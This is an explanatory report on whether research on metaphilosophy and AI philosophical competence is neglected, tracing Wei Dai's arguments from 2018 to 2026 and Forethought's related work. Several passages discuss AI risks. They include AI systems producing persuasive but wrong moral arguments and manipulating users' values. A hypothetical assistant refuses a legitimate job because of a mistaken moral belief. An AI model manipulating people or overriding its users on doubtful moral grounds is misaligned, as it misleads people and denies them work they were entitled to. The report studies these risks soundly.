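# How neglected is research on metaphilosophy and AI philosophical competence?

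## What is the work that is said to be neglected?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the word also means an understanding of philosophical reasoning explicit enough for people to judge or build an AI system that does philosophy. AI philosophical competence is an AI system's ability to reach well-founded conclusions on questions that no experiment or proof can settle, such as what is valuable, which beings matter morally and how to decide under deep uncertainty.

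Metaphilosophy and AI philosophical competence became topics in AI safety because AI systems do a growing share of people's thinking, and some of what they do depends on answers to philosophical questions, often without anyone noticing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has argued for years that very few people are trying to prevent serious mistakes about such questions. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published an interview with him on whether the philosophical competence of the leading systems will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Whether he is right about how few people do this work depends on what the work includes.

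### Philosophical errors

In this debate, a philosophical error is a wrong or premature answer to a philosophical question that people or machines act on at large scale, in ways that may be hard to reverse. Factory farming would reflect such an error if animals matter as much as some philosophers think. Dai cites farmed animals and nuclear weapons as areas where humanity has already created opportunities for such mistakes, and he expects advances in AI to create many more. Three of his seven examples show why an AI that follows orders is not enough.

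One problem is the premature lock-in of values. A government with very capable AI might decide that its moral and political outlook is correct, and instruct its systems to enforce that outlook indefinitely, train every successor on it and resist later attempts at change. Past generations were very confident in their views on slavery, but their descendants could drop those views because nobody had the means to make them permanent. Obedient AI would not protect against this, because the more reliably it obeys, the more completely the lock-in succeeds. Lock-in can also happen unintentionally. In a podcast episode on handing important decisions to AI, Forethought considered the possibility that people will select against moral conclusions that look weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

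Dai also lists mistakes related to commitment races. In a dispute between two powerful agents, such as states or the AI systems acting for them, if one can irrevocably commit to fight unless the other gives way, and can prove that it has done so, the other does best to give way. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, even before it has thought through what it is committing to. If both commit, they fight a war that neither wanted. When to make such commitments, and how to respond to those of others, are questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Dai worked on decision theory for years, and in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he reports that he and others made some progress but found a full solution hard. Perfectly obedient AI systems would not avert the war, because each would make the commitment its owner orders, probably faster and more credibly than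 a human diplomat could.

The list also includes failing to prevent "mindcrime", the mistreatment of minds inside AI systems. A capable system might run detailed simulations of people to predict them, or train many learning programs by reward and penalty. If some of these programs can suffer, a data centre could contain a great deal of suffering that nobody sees. An owner who believes there is nothing to protect will not tell the AI to protect these programs, and an obedient AI will not do so on its own. Another entry is that the process of creating and aligning an AI might itself be unethical. If the AI is a mind with interests of its own, training it to obey may be part of what makes the process wrong.

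An obedient AI could help its users avoid all this if they asked it to. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) includes this among five ways in which things might go well. On this route, AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and serve their users' wishes, and enough users care about getting philosophy right. (The other routes are to solve the important philosophical problems in advance, to solve metaphilosophy and program in the result, to have AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans, and to halt technological progress for a long period of reflection.) One commenter thought the corrigible route the most promising, because overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their own values drifting and can tell the AI to guard against it. Dai answered that competition would push AI providers to serve careless users too, and that the questions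 an AI puts to its users may themselves corrupt the users' judgement. The two did not settle the matter, though the commenter was unsure what to do about people who set out to corrupt others' values and agreed that corrigible AI with good overseers does not clearly solve that problem. Even the optimistic version needs users who see that there is a philosophical question and want a good answer to it, as well as an obedient AI.

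The word "error" assumes that some answers are better than others, and not everybody accepts this. One commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought it plausible that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. In the guest post *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even someone with serious doubts about whether philosophical questions have right answers can use the concept of a philosophical error. For example, someone who thinks moral truth is only what people would endorse after careful reflection can still call it an error to act irreversibly on a view those people would have given up a year later.

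### Metaphilosophy and competence

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophers eventually found methods for some kinds of question. They stopped trying to solve scientific problems one at a time by philosophical argument and worked on scientific method instead. Logic and the philosophy of mathematics played a similar role for mathematical problems. Metaphilosophy would likewise study the method of philosophy itself. Dai would consider it solved once people understand doing philosophy at least as well as they now understand doing mathematics or science.

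Philosophers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof, which ends an argument among mathematicians. They can keep producing objections and replies to objections, and perhaps no number of rounds would be enough to resolve a question. Dai likens philosophy to a machine that may revise its output for as long as it runs. It may settle on the right answer in the end, but an observer can never tell whether its current answer is final.

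An AI could be competent at philosophy without anyone having solved metaphilosophy, as human philosophers are, but it would be hard to tell whether it was. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: people propose ideas, they evaluate them, and past arguments change how they do both in ways that nobody can observe. Machine learning might be able to imitate the evaluation, but there is little training data for proposing new ideas and none for the hidden changes. So a system that learns from what philosophers write might agree with them on every test and still disagree with them on a new kind of problem. Without a better understanding of metaphilosophy, its builders would have no good way to find this out beforehand.

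### What alignment and misuse prevention leave over

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using AI to cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. A hypothetical case shows what problems would remain if both succeeded.

A company trains reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties, in simulated worlds. Its chief engineer asks her AI assistant for the cheapest training scheme and tells it to disregard the agents' welfare, because she is sure that only living organisms can suffer. The assistant finds that severe penalties speed up learning and uses them to train a million copies of the agents. Suppose she is wrong, and agents of this design do suffer.

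The assistant understood the engineer and did what she intended, so an alignment researcher who tests for that would find no fault in it. A misuse team would find none either, because she means no harm, breaks no law and builds no weapon. All of the damage comes from a false belief about which beings matter. Dai mentions the question of whether the moral circle should include insects and reinforcement-learning algorithms as a case where people face a situation unlike those they learned from.

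Simply making the assistant more assertive would not help. If it refused the job because it believed that the agents matter as much as people, and that belief were false, the company would spend its money on the comfort of mere software. A civilisation that made the same mistake could sacrifice a great deal of human welfare. A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* preferred, other things being equal, an AI with no capacity for philosophy, fearing that an AI capable of philosophy might conclude, for example, that insects are more important than humans. The engineer needs an assistant that recognises her premise as an open question, tells her so and has the philosophical competence to weigh the considerations well. She also needs metaphilosophy, an account of what good weighing consists of, to know whether she should trust the result.

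"Alignment" can be defined broadly enough to include work on philosophical error. A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* granted this for intent alignment, but suspected that people would then use the broad definition to justify research that addresses only the narrow one. The broad definition would also make the shortage of researchers seem to disappear, because it would count every alignment researcher as working on philosophical error, whatever they study.

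### Three ways to count

Another objection, from a commenter on the same post, is that the term "metaphilosophy" is "so hopelessly broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it. This is fair as a point about counting, because a figure for the size of the effort means little without a boundary on what to include. Three boundaries are useful.

The narrow count includes only work on metaphilosophy itself or on making AI systems good at philosophy. One example is *Can AI do philosophy?*, in which Bentham's Bulldog proposes, among other things, that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, and that developers use the grades to improve the systems.

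The middle count adds strategy research on how philosophical errors might arise and how to avoid them, and AI tools that help people reason. An example of this research is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss the challenges that very rapid, AI-driven progress would bring.

The wide count adds academic philosophy of AI and philosophers who work at AI companies. It includes a journal article on whether a language model can have beliefs, even if its author has no interest in making AI better at philosophy.

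Research on whether AI systems can suffer is closely related but falls outside the narrow count, because it tries to answer one philosophical question and doesn't address the general skill of answering them. Decision theory is excluded for the same reason, although a commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* was pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy before philosophers have solved a good number of such particular problems. Because people also divide their time, staff counts often use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one.

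### What "neglected" means

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources a problem receives, which people use as a guide to how much one more person or dollar would add. It comes from a framework with two other factors, importance and tractability. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, gave an early informal statement of it. GiveWell Labs was a project to find promising causes for philanthropists, and it later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues were looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic money and activity relative to their importance, their tractability and the opportunities around them. EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits him with the original framework and Owen Cotton-Barratt with the quantitative version of late 2014, which has these definitions:

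- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When one multiplies the three, "% of the problem solved" cancels, and so does "% increase in resources". What remains is

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra person or dollar

The third ratio is large when a field is small. Adding one person to a problem raises the resources by 10% if ten people already work on it, and by 0.1% if a thousand do.

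In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived nearly the same structure from a model of research. He assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is total spending on the problem so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. When other funders are active, current annual spending replaces z. The choice between total and annual spending matters a good deal for philosophy, because people have worked on some of its problems for thousands of years, while the effort to make AI good at them is recent.

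The constant k is p / ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, a bad guess about how much work a problem still needs seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for problems that are probably impossible, or out of reach for now. Someone who doubts that there is any correct way to do philosophy is in effect saying that p is close to zero, in which case it hardly matters how few people work on metaphilosophy. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, also reports that over the last decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance than on the other factors.

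*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, from people consciously working on the problem, and allows for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of tractability. General training that happens to make an AI a better philosopher would be indirect effort. 80,000 Hours also says that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Multiplying the importance of avoiding every philosophical error of the AI era by a neglectedness estimate based on the narrow count breaks that rule, because strategy researchers and academic philosophers are also working on parts of the larger problem.

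## Who has said that it is neglected, and what exactly did they say?

Most of the complaints that this research is neglected come from Wei Dai, who made them between 2018 and 2026 in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people interested in AI safety discuss their work. His account of what was missing changed. At first he wanted AI safety researchers to notice a particular risk. Later he said that philosophers weren't working on the problem, then that almost no one was, and most recently that there was too little time to do the work. Other people have agreed with him, nearly always in reply to something he wrote.

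### Overlooked problems, 2018–2019

In December 2018 Dai described two problems concerning human values that he thought AI safety researchers were neglecting. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make them go wrong, and on situations unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human moral judgement to be more robust.

One problem Dai described was that AI systems that sincerely try to help could corrupt their users' values by accident. They might put people in such novel situations, or give them so much power so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. They might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The other problem was deliberate manipulation, where Dai thought attackers have the advantage. An attacker's AI can learn what works because it can easily check whether its target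 has accepted a new value. A defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to specify the difference.

Dai asked in the comments why he seemed to be the first person to publicise this parallel between humans and machine-learning systems. When he had raised it with safety researchers before, most had not answered. One commenter agreed that people discussed the issue too little, but had seen many discussions of it in other terms. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, pointed out that people who agree with a post usually say nothing, so he read silence as a weak sign of agreement. He also found it harder to publish papers on the topic. Another commenter supported work on the problem but believed he was much better placed to work on his own approach to intent alignment (making an AI try to do what its users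 want).

In a companion post, Dai warned that even an aligned AI might speed up progress in a bad direction, compared with a world without AI. He wrote that more AI safety researchers needed to pay attention to this risk, but he did not estimate how many already did.

Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) grew out of a question he had asked Will MacAskill in an online Q&A. Dai suggested that philosophers might be staying away because they did not know how many alignment problems they could help with, and he listed those that had come up in his own thinking. The list includes the nature of philosophy and what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which belong to the narrow count. Many other entries are particular questions, such as how to settle the standard debates in decision theory or how an AI should combine different users' preferences.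 One reader, who also wanted more philosophers in AI safety, would have preferred them to examine the arguments for why AI safety matters and the concepts those arguments rely on, such as "agency".

Six years later, Dai reported that a few philosophers had called the list helpful or promised to think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete follow-up.

### "Virtually nobody else", 2023

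In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why "virtually nobody else" was interested in metaphilosophy or in ensuring AI philosophical competence, while other areas of AI safety were attracting more money and talent. He granted that people might doubt they could make progress, but he said this would not explain why so few of them even raised the alarm. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk that he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem.

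He had moved from science through the philosophy of science, probability theory and decision theory to metaphilosophy. In retrospect, he wrote, each step left behind something like 90–99% of his fellow travellers. At that rate, four steps would leave between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, so the figure is better read as a description of how isolated he felt than as an estimate.

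He also described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations and without giving their names:

- Person A is fairly confident that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across the board, will gain a big lead. If it is aligned, it can quickly make uploads, which are human minds running on computers, and people can then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions.
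- Person B thinks that ensuring AI philosophical competence will not be very hard, and has a specific idea for it but has been too busy to publish or discuss it.
- Person C keeps metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while spending most of their time on other AI safety work.
- Person D considers the problem important and too neglected, but has a comparative advantage in intent alignment.

Only D is on record as calling the problem neglected. If A or B is right, the small effort may not be a mistake. Each of the four has a sensible reason for doing something else, so none of them works on it full time. B's idea doesn't help anyone check whether the problem is easy, and one commenter asked to see it, even as a one-paragraph summary.

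Several people answered Dai's question directly. One of them, apparently Connor Leahy from how others in the thread address him, said that he cared about the subject but knew of no good institutions, norms, groups or funding for it. He added that advocating something so odd would reduce the credibility he needed for more practical causes. He expected humanity to die without very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, so he could not justify giving metaphilosophy more than some late-night or weekend thought. Dai replied that the lack of institutions was also an opportunity, and asked whether Leahy had ever seen an attempt to discuss the subject backfire. Leahy answered that such topics sound utterly alien outside a small community, for instance to a politician worried about job losses. Both thought that almost nobody was working on metaphilosophy, but they disagreed about how soon anyone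 needed to.

A commenter who had been a philosophy graduate student doubted that Dai's path was so lonely. He guessed that a few hundred people a year follow it into philosophy departments, where they decide they will never answer all the questions and settle for publishing well in a sub-field. These people would appear only in the wide count, if at all.

Another commenter put part of the responsibility on Dai, arguing that someone who wants to start a field has to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had built a community around "rationality" with long series of essays and even fan fiction, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had attracted a number of researchers with its work on theoretical alignment. Dai had published no comparable stream of primers or progress reports on metaphilosophy. He had thought about funding a prize or grant programme himself,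 but was inclined against it. His reasons included inertia, doubt that it would achieve anything, and fear of attracting people who do not think well enough. Since hardly anyone had tried to recruit people to the field, it is harder to infer from its small size that the subject is not worth studying.

### No agenda and no mentors, 2024

In January 2024 Dai imagined a saner civilisation, in which large numbers of philosophy professors would work with AI researchers to improve AI's philosophical reasoning. It would offer massive prizes for outside ideas, and perhaps debate slowing AI development until research on metaphilosophy caught up. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred asked Dai what people should do in the actual world. He wrote that Dai's writings had persuaded him that AI safety researchers had overlooked the area and that more of them should move into it, but that he found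 it hard to imagine anyone doing so.

He named three obstacles. As far as he knew, nobody had written a research agenda that divides the task of getting advanced AI to do philosophy well into manageable problems. Training programmes for junior researchers, such as MATS, had no stream where newcomers could try the work under a mentor. Money and social rewards also drew promising people towards empirical work on intent alignment. He thought the incentives were much harder to fix than the other two obstacles, because working on something weirder takes financial security and a disregard for status.

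The obstacles also reinforce one another, because a mentor has little to assign to a newcomer without an agenda, and few people other than newcomers might write one.

Dai answered that grantmakers could fund research in the area and say publicly that they do. Machine-learning researchers could fine-tune a language model (train it further) to reason better about philosophy and see how much it improves. They could also train a copy of a model purely to persuade, work out how its internal numerical settings had changed, and subtract that change from the original. He hoped the resulting model would rely less on persuasive tricks that are not valid reasoning. The subtraction might also remove some of the model's ability to give good arguments, because those persuade people too.

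He asked others to design hard-to-game benchmarks that would motivate people to work on the problem, and to think about what would make politicians or AI company leaders take it seriously. Above all, he asked people to talk about it. Readers usually upvoted his posts but wrote few supporting comments, so he could not tell who agreed with him. He suspected that this lack of visible support might hold people back as much as anything on Aldred's list.

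He worried about partial success, though. Almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy at that time, but if the systems seemed to improve more than they had, many more people might trust them and be hard to talk out of it. A benchmark that developers learned to game would encourage this mistake.

Ten days after his comment, Aldred added the encouraging news that MacAskill had started looking into neglected AI topics outside alignment, with a view to perhaps founding a research institution. Another forum post, which also welcomed MacAskill's interest, described three technical approaches to making AI wiser. It ranked broad preparation of AI systems for philosophically complex, high-stakes questions as the most valuable if it worked, but the least tractable.

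### A collider without physicists, 2025

By 2025 Dai was also complaining about who AI companies employ. He asked Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, why so few philosophers worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. Dai knew of only one, Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Ord replied that about 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these possibilities and would probably not change their life's work if they had. He estimated that perhaps 50 engage with AI safety or effective altruism. Some of them, he said, had not seen Dai's list, and some were not convinced that its problems were the best use of their time.

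Ord added that people in AI safety showed little desire for such work. He said they probably wouldn't let it inform how AI is deployed unless its author also worked hard to meet the right people and convince them to take it seriously. If he is right, recruiting philosophers would not be enough, because few people would use their results.

Dai found this alarming. AI companies were by then together worth trillions of dollars, yet their alignment teams had almost no professional philosophical oversight and relied on their own philosophical beliefs. He compared this to building a particle collider or a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

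Dai somewhat overstated the shortage. A philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time replied that he knew of at least a few philosophers working on alignment at Anthropic. He added that academic philosophers already discuss a fair number of the questions on Dai's list, including the nature of philosophy and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He agreed that more people should work on such questions, but had decided not to himself, mainly because they are so hard to settle.

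The comparison also fails in a way that Dai partly acknowledged. Physicists working on a collider use theory that other physicists accept, but alignment researchers could not learn a settled ethics or metaphilosophy from a philosopher, because there is none. Dai thought this made their situation even worse. It does make the project riskier, but it also weakens the case for hiring philosophers as a remedy, since ten philosophers might bring ten incompatible answers. Dai conceded that professional oversight had not worked out well in bioethics. He blamed it for the lack, during the COVID pandemic, of human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He took this as evidence that civilisation is far from ready for the transition to advanced AI, but he did not think it entitled alignment researchers to improvise.

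In late 2025 Dai gave alignment researchers a more specific warning about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. He compared it to security experts' advice that programmers not "roll their own" cryptography, meaning that they should not rely on a cipher they invented before others have reviewed it extensively. He said researchers were free to think up new metaethical theories, but should not build highly consequential systems that depend on them. He recommended designs that would turn out well, or at least acceptably, under every metaethical position that people now find plausible, or else working on metaphilosophy. If both looked too hard, researchers should say so to their bosses, governments and the public.

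A reader wondered why inventing one's own metaphilosophy would be better than inventing one's own metaethics. Dai answered that philosophers had already put far more effort into metaethics, so an easy breakthrough that everybody could accept was less likely in that field. He did not think such a breakthrough was very likely in metaphilosophy either. This is a neglectedness argument of the kind Cotton-Barratt formalised.

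### Illegible problems

Dai's posts of November 2025 also offered an explanation of the neglect. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it appears unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. There is then a high risk that leaders will go ahead even though nobody has solved it. (He notes that legibility is really a matter of degree.)

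Suppose a company's newest system sometimes ignores instructions and also gives persuasive but wrong moral advice. The company's leaders notice the disobedience and postpone the release, but they don't notice that the advice is bad. If researchers then fix the disobedience, they remove the only reason for the delay, and the public gets the bad advice sooner. For this reason, Dai claims that work on highly legible problems, those that leaders can easily recognize, has low or even negative expected value for someone trying to reduce existential risk. His claim is stronger than the usual argument from neglectedness, which implies only that one more researcher adds little to a crowded field.

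*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists the issues that Dai has spent years trying to make visible. One is the need for AI philosophical competence, both for safety research that relies on AI help and for avoiding catastrophic philosophical errors after AGI arrives. In the closing remarks, Dai calls AI philosophical competence "largely still illegible and hence neglected". He sees some hope that future AI advisers might explain such problems to decision-makers. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need the same neglected competence.

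The idea also changed what he wanted from philosophers. He told the philosopher who had corrected him about Anthropic that they should first make the hard problems more legible to AI researchers, key decision-makers and the public, and that he did not necessarily want them to try to solve the problems directly. The philosopher agreed that this would be valuable, mainly because people would then be more likely to use future AI systems to solve the problems.

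One reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought that Dai had identified a common but unstated crux, and another wanted concrete examples, which the post lacked. A third doubted that legible problems would stop a release, because they expected competitive pressure to push leaders to deploy a system even with clear evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. If that is right, solving legible problems does not bring deployment forward by much, and Dai has no reason to call that work harmful, though the illegible problems would remain.

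It is also hard to test whether illegibility explains the neglect, because leaders who ignore a problem may have failed to see it, or may have understood it and judged it unimportant. The four colleagues of 2023 offer a little evidence. All understood the problem well enough to have a position on it but still spent their time on other things, so illegibility cannot be the whole explanation.

Dai might no longer be satisfied even if more researchers joined the field. In another post he wrote that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by the history of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He feared that a new movement to solve such problems could do harm unless it said early on that they may be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development. Otherwise its members, whose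 jobs and reputations would depend on having good solutions, would make agreement on a pause harder to reach. This is in some tension with his 2024 advice that funders should enter the field and say so publicly.

In a June 2026 Forethought interview, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed illegible problems and whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical questions or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. At least one podcast episode has now covered the subject, so Dai's 2023 remark about the lack of podcast coverage is out of date.

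### The objection to the word

Some of Dai's readers think the name "metaphilosophy" drives people away. In a later LessWrong thread, a commenter who otherwise supported the work told Dai that people bring baggage to the word "philosophy", which primes them to reuse clumsy intuitions on an effort that is trying to be different. The commenter added that many famous philosophers, including Plato, Kant and Hegel, also did metaphilosophy, so the word doesn't convey much that is new, and that many people have a stock image of the "guy who uses the word metaphilosophy" as somebody to avoid. The commenter suggested replacements including "Rigorous Epistemology", "Insight-seeking" and "Taking Responsibility", but admitted to not having tried very hard.

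In the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one reader felt that some of his own thinking might count as metaphilosophy, but he was wary of the label. He preferred to start from interesting questions and see later whether they form a natural category. Another pointed out that many people in AI safety disdain academic philosophy and might describe the same concern as one about metacognition or concept formation.

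Nobody in these threads tested whether a different name would attract more people. But if some researchers do the work under other names, anyone who searches for "metaphilosophy" will underestimate the size of the field.

### Voices and measurements

Dai based his view on the podcasts he had heard, the people he knew and the replies he received, and never claimed to have measured the neglect. In 2024 he wrote that he did not think he had ever heard a professional philosopher publicly worry that AI might be relatively incompetent at philosophy. He was a self-described outsider to academic philosophy and was also far from the organisations that might hire philosophers, so he was poorly placed to notice unpublicised work in either, as his mistake about Anthropic shows. Ord knows the field well, but his figure of 50 was a guess. Aldred's statements about agendas and training streams are the easiest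 to check, since one published agenda or one mentored stream would refute them, but he too was speaking only from what he knew.

Besides Dai, only Aldred and the commenter who disliked the word clearly argued in public that too few people work on metaphilosophy or AI philosophical competence. A generous count would be about half a dozen. It would add colleague D, whose view is known only through Dai; the philosopher who thought that more people should work on the questions in Dai's list; a newcomer who called the agenda important and neglected but admitted to not having a full picture of it; and perhaps the 2018 commenter who found the corruption of human values under-discussed. None of them raised the complaint independently of Dai. Aldred said that Dai's writings had persuaded him, and the others were all replying to Dai or discussing his ideas.

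The commenter who disliked the word made the most modest version of the complaint. They argued that AI safety needs a portfolio of approaches in case its current plans rest on bad assumptions, and that work on metaphilosophy plausibly belongs in that portfolio but was "conspicuously absent". They asked an opponent whether even 1 FTE would be too many. The opponent did not object to some work of this kind if its scope was much narrower than solving every problem, and thought Forethought was already more or less doing it under the name "AI macrostrategy". The commenter did not think Forethought's work was what Dai means by metaphilosophy.

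## What does Forethought do about philosophical error?

Forethought does more of the work that Dai has asked for than most organisations do, although his readers disagree about how much of it qualifies. Besides philosophical error, Forethought studies coups, military AI, the speed of AI progress and the governance of space.

### Origins

Will MacAskill, one of Forethought's founders, was a moral philosopher at Oxford. In 2023 he wrote in *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*, his short posts on the EA Forum, that he was looking into ways to improve the lives of future generations other than the usual work on existential risk. He named digital sentience and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible.

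In early 2024 MacAskill announced that he would spend the next six months on Grand Challenges, with a view to continuing for several years. These are hard-to-reverse decisions that humanity will face even if technical alignment succeeds, such as what rights to give digital beings and who controls an automated military. If AI compresses centuries of progress into months or years, people will have to make many of these decisions quickly. MacAskill asked readers to imagine eleventh-century Europe going through the next thousand years of intellectual and technological change in a few years, and found it hard to see how its decisions could have gone well.

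MacAskill was interested "above all" in the underlying challenge of keeping good processes of deliberation going while all this happens. He hoped to turn the long reflection into somewhat realistic proposals. Dai shares the worry but asks what makes reasoning good, rather than which institutions people should reason in.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave two reasons for the change of direction. He had come to take seriously the idea that human-level AI might arrive within three to five years. He had also attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and had since seen how influential such early work on misalignment became.

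Forethought began as a collection of shared documents and a series of seminars. MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024 and announced it publicly on 11 March 2025. They kept the legal and administrative structure of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an earlier project in which MacAskill was involved. The foundation's fellowships and other activities had ended. Forethought considers itself a new project, so this report does not count the foundation's output as Forethought's.

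### Staff and money

At its launch, Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, all from two wealthy donors it did not name, and was seeking another $1–2 million. By the end of 2025 its plans had grown considerably. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 baseline budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE and an expansion budget of $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE. Both come to about $318,000 per FTE, including programmes and overheads. The baseline was funded until mid-December 2026. To extend it to June 2027, Forethought needed $2.4 million more, or $3.9 million with the expansion.

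Forethought reported during the same round that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, in a post on Manifund, a website where projects raise money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was the major funder of several organisations that MacAskill had co-founded, but MacAskill wrote that it had not funded Forethought and was unlikely to do so for the time being. Coefficient Giving has endorsed Forethought and recommended it to other donors, but could not fund it directly, according to Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who gave Forethought a grant through Manifund. Nanda added that he had not engaged much with Forethought's research himself and was relying largely on the opinions of people he respects.

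In October 2026 Forethought's *About us* page named 13 staff, nine of them in research roles. That is close to the baseline plan, though it counts people rather than full-time equivalents. One of the nine, Avi Parrack, had left by 10 November. The list did not include Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

### How a surviving civilisation could lose most of the future's value

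*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published on the day of its launch, argues that AI might bring a century of progress in a decade, which would create many challenges besides misalignment. At least one of these, the rights of digital beings, is a philosophical question about who matters morally. Others, such as the control of new weapons, are mostly political. The paper is relevant to philosophical error mainly because of its claim about speed. Moral views have often improved because people had generations to argue about them, and a society that must decide within a few years has to use the views it already holds.

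The *Better Futures* series, which Forethought dates to August 2025, is more directly about the value that such mistakes could lose. In the series, MacAskill aims to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing catastrophes such as extinction. The host Toby, introducing a podcast interview with Moorhouse called *Will there be an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the argument that improving these futures may do at least as much good as raising the odds of survival.

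A calculation shows how that could be true. Let s be the probability that humanity survives, and v the average value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best future it could achieve. If extinction is worth nothing, the expected value is s × v. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 90% and v is 20%, so the expected value is 18%. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 20%, while doubling v would raise it to 36%.

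The result depends on v being low. If survivors would reach 95% of the best possible value without any special effort, removing the risk of extinction would add 9.5 percentage points, while perfecting the future would add only 4.5. The main question is therefore whether a civilisation that avoids catastrophe will tend to correct its remaining mistakes. Philosophical error is one reason to doubt that it will. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and stable for a million years and still treat most of its digital minds as tools. If those minds can suffer, the civilisation might have lost most of its potential value without seeing anything in its history as a disaster.

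It would be hard to aim for a near-best future without knowing what one looks like. Forethought proposes mapping out a "viatopia", a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future. People could try to reach such a state before they agree on the final goal. They would still need some philosophical judgement to recognise a viatopia, because whether a state is likely to lead to a good future depends partly on what is good. But they might agree that locking in one government's morality is a bad idea, even if they disagree about everything in that morality.

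### AI that helps people reason

Forethought also studies how AI might improve people's "epistemics", meaning how they form beliefs and make decisions. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in Forethought's first year, argues for investing much more in speeding up AI that improves reasoning and coordination or reduces risks, so that people have better tools for thinking before they face the most dangerous systems. Forethought says this research informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation, which is some evidence that it reached people who could build such tools.

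In April 2026 Forethought followed it with *AI for AI for Epistemics*, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* and *AI for decision advice*. AI tools for epistemics could prevent some philosophical errors indirectly. An assistant that lists the strongest objections to a plan might have warned the engineer in the earlier example that her learning agents may be able to suffer. However, a tool that checks facts or forecasts is much easier to build than one that evaluates a moral argument. A forecast eventually comes true or not, so the tool's developers can find out how good it is.

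In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, research fellow James Tillman suggests another reason why AI might be slower to improve at philosophy. He discusses models that perform better when they use more computing power on a single task. Early reasoning models seem to have benefited only up to roughly the amount they had used per task in training. A model that had reasoned for at most 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in training would not benefit from using a million. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that limit. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

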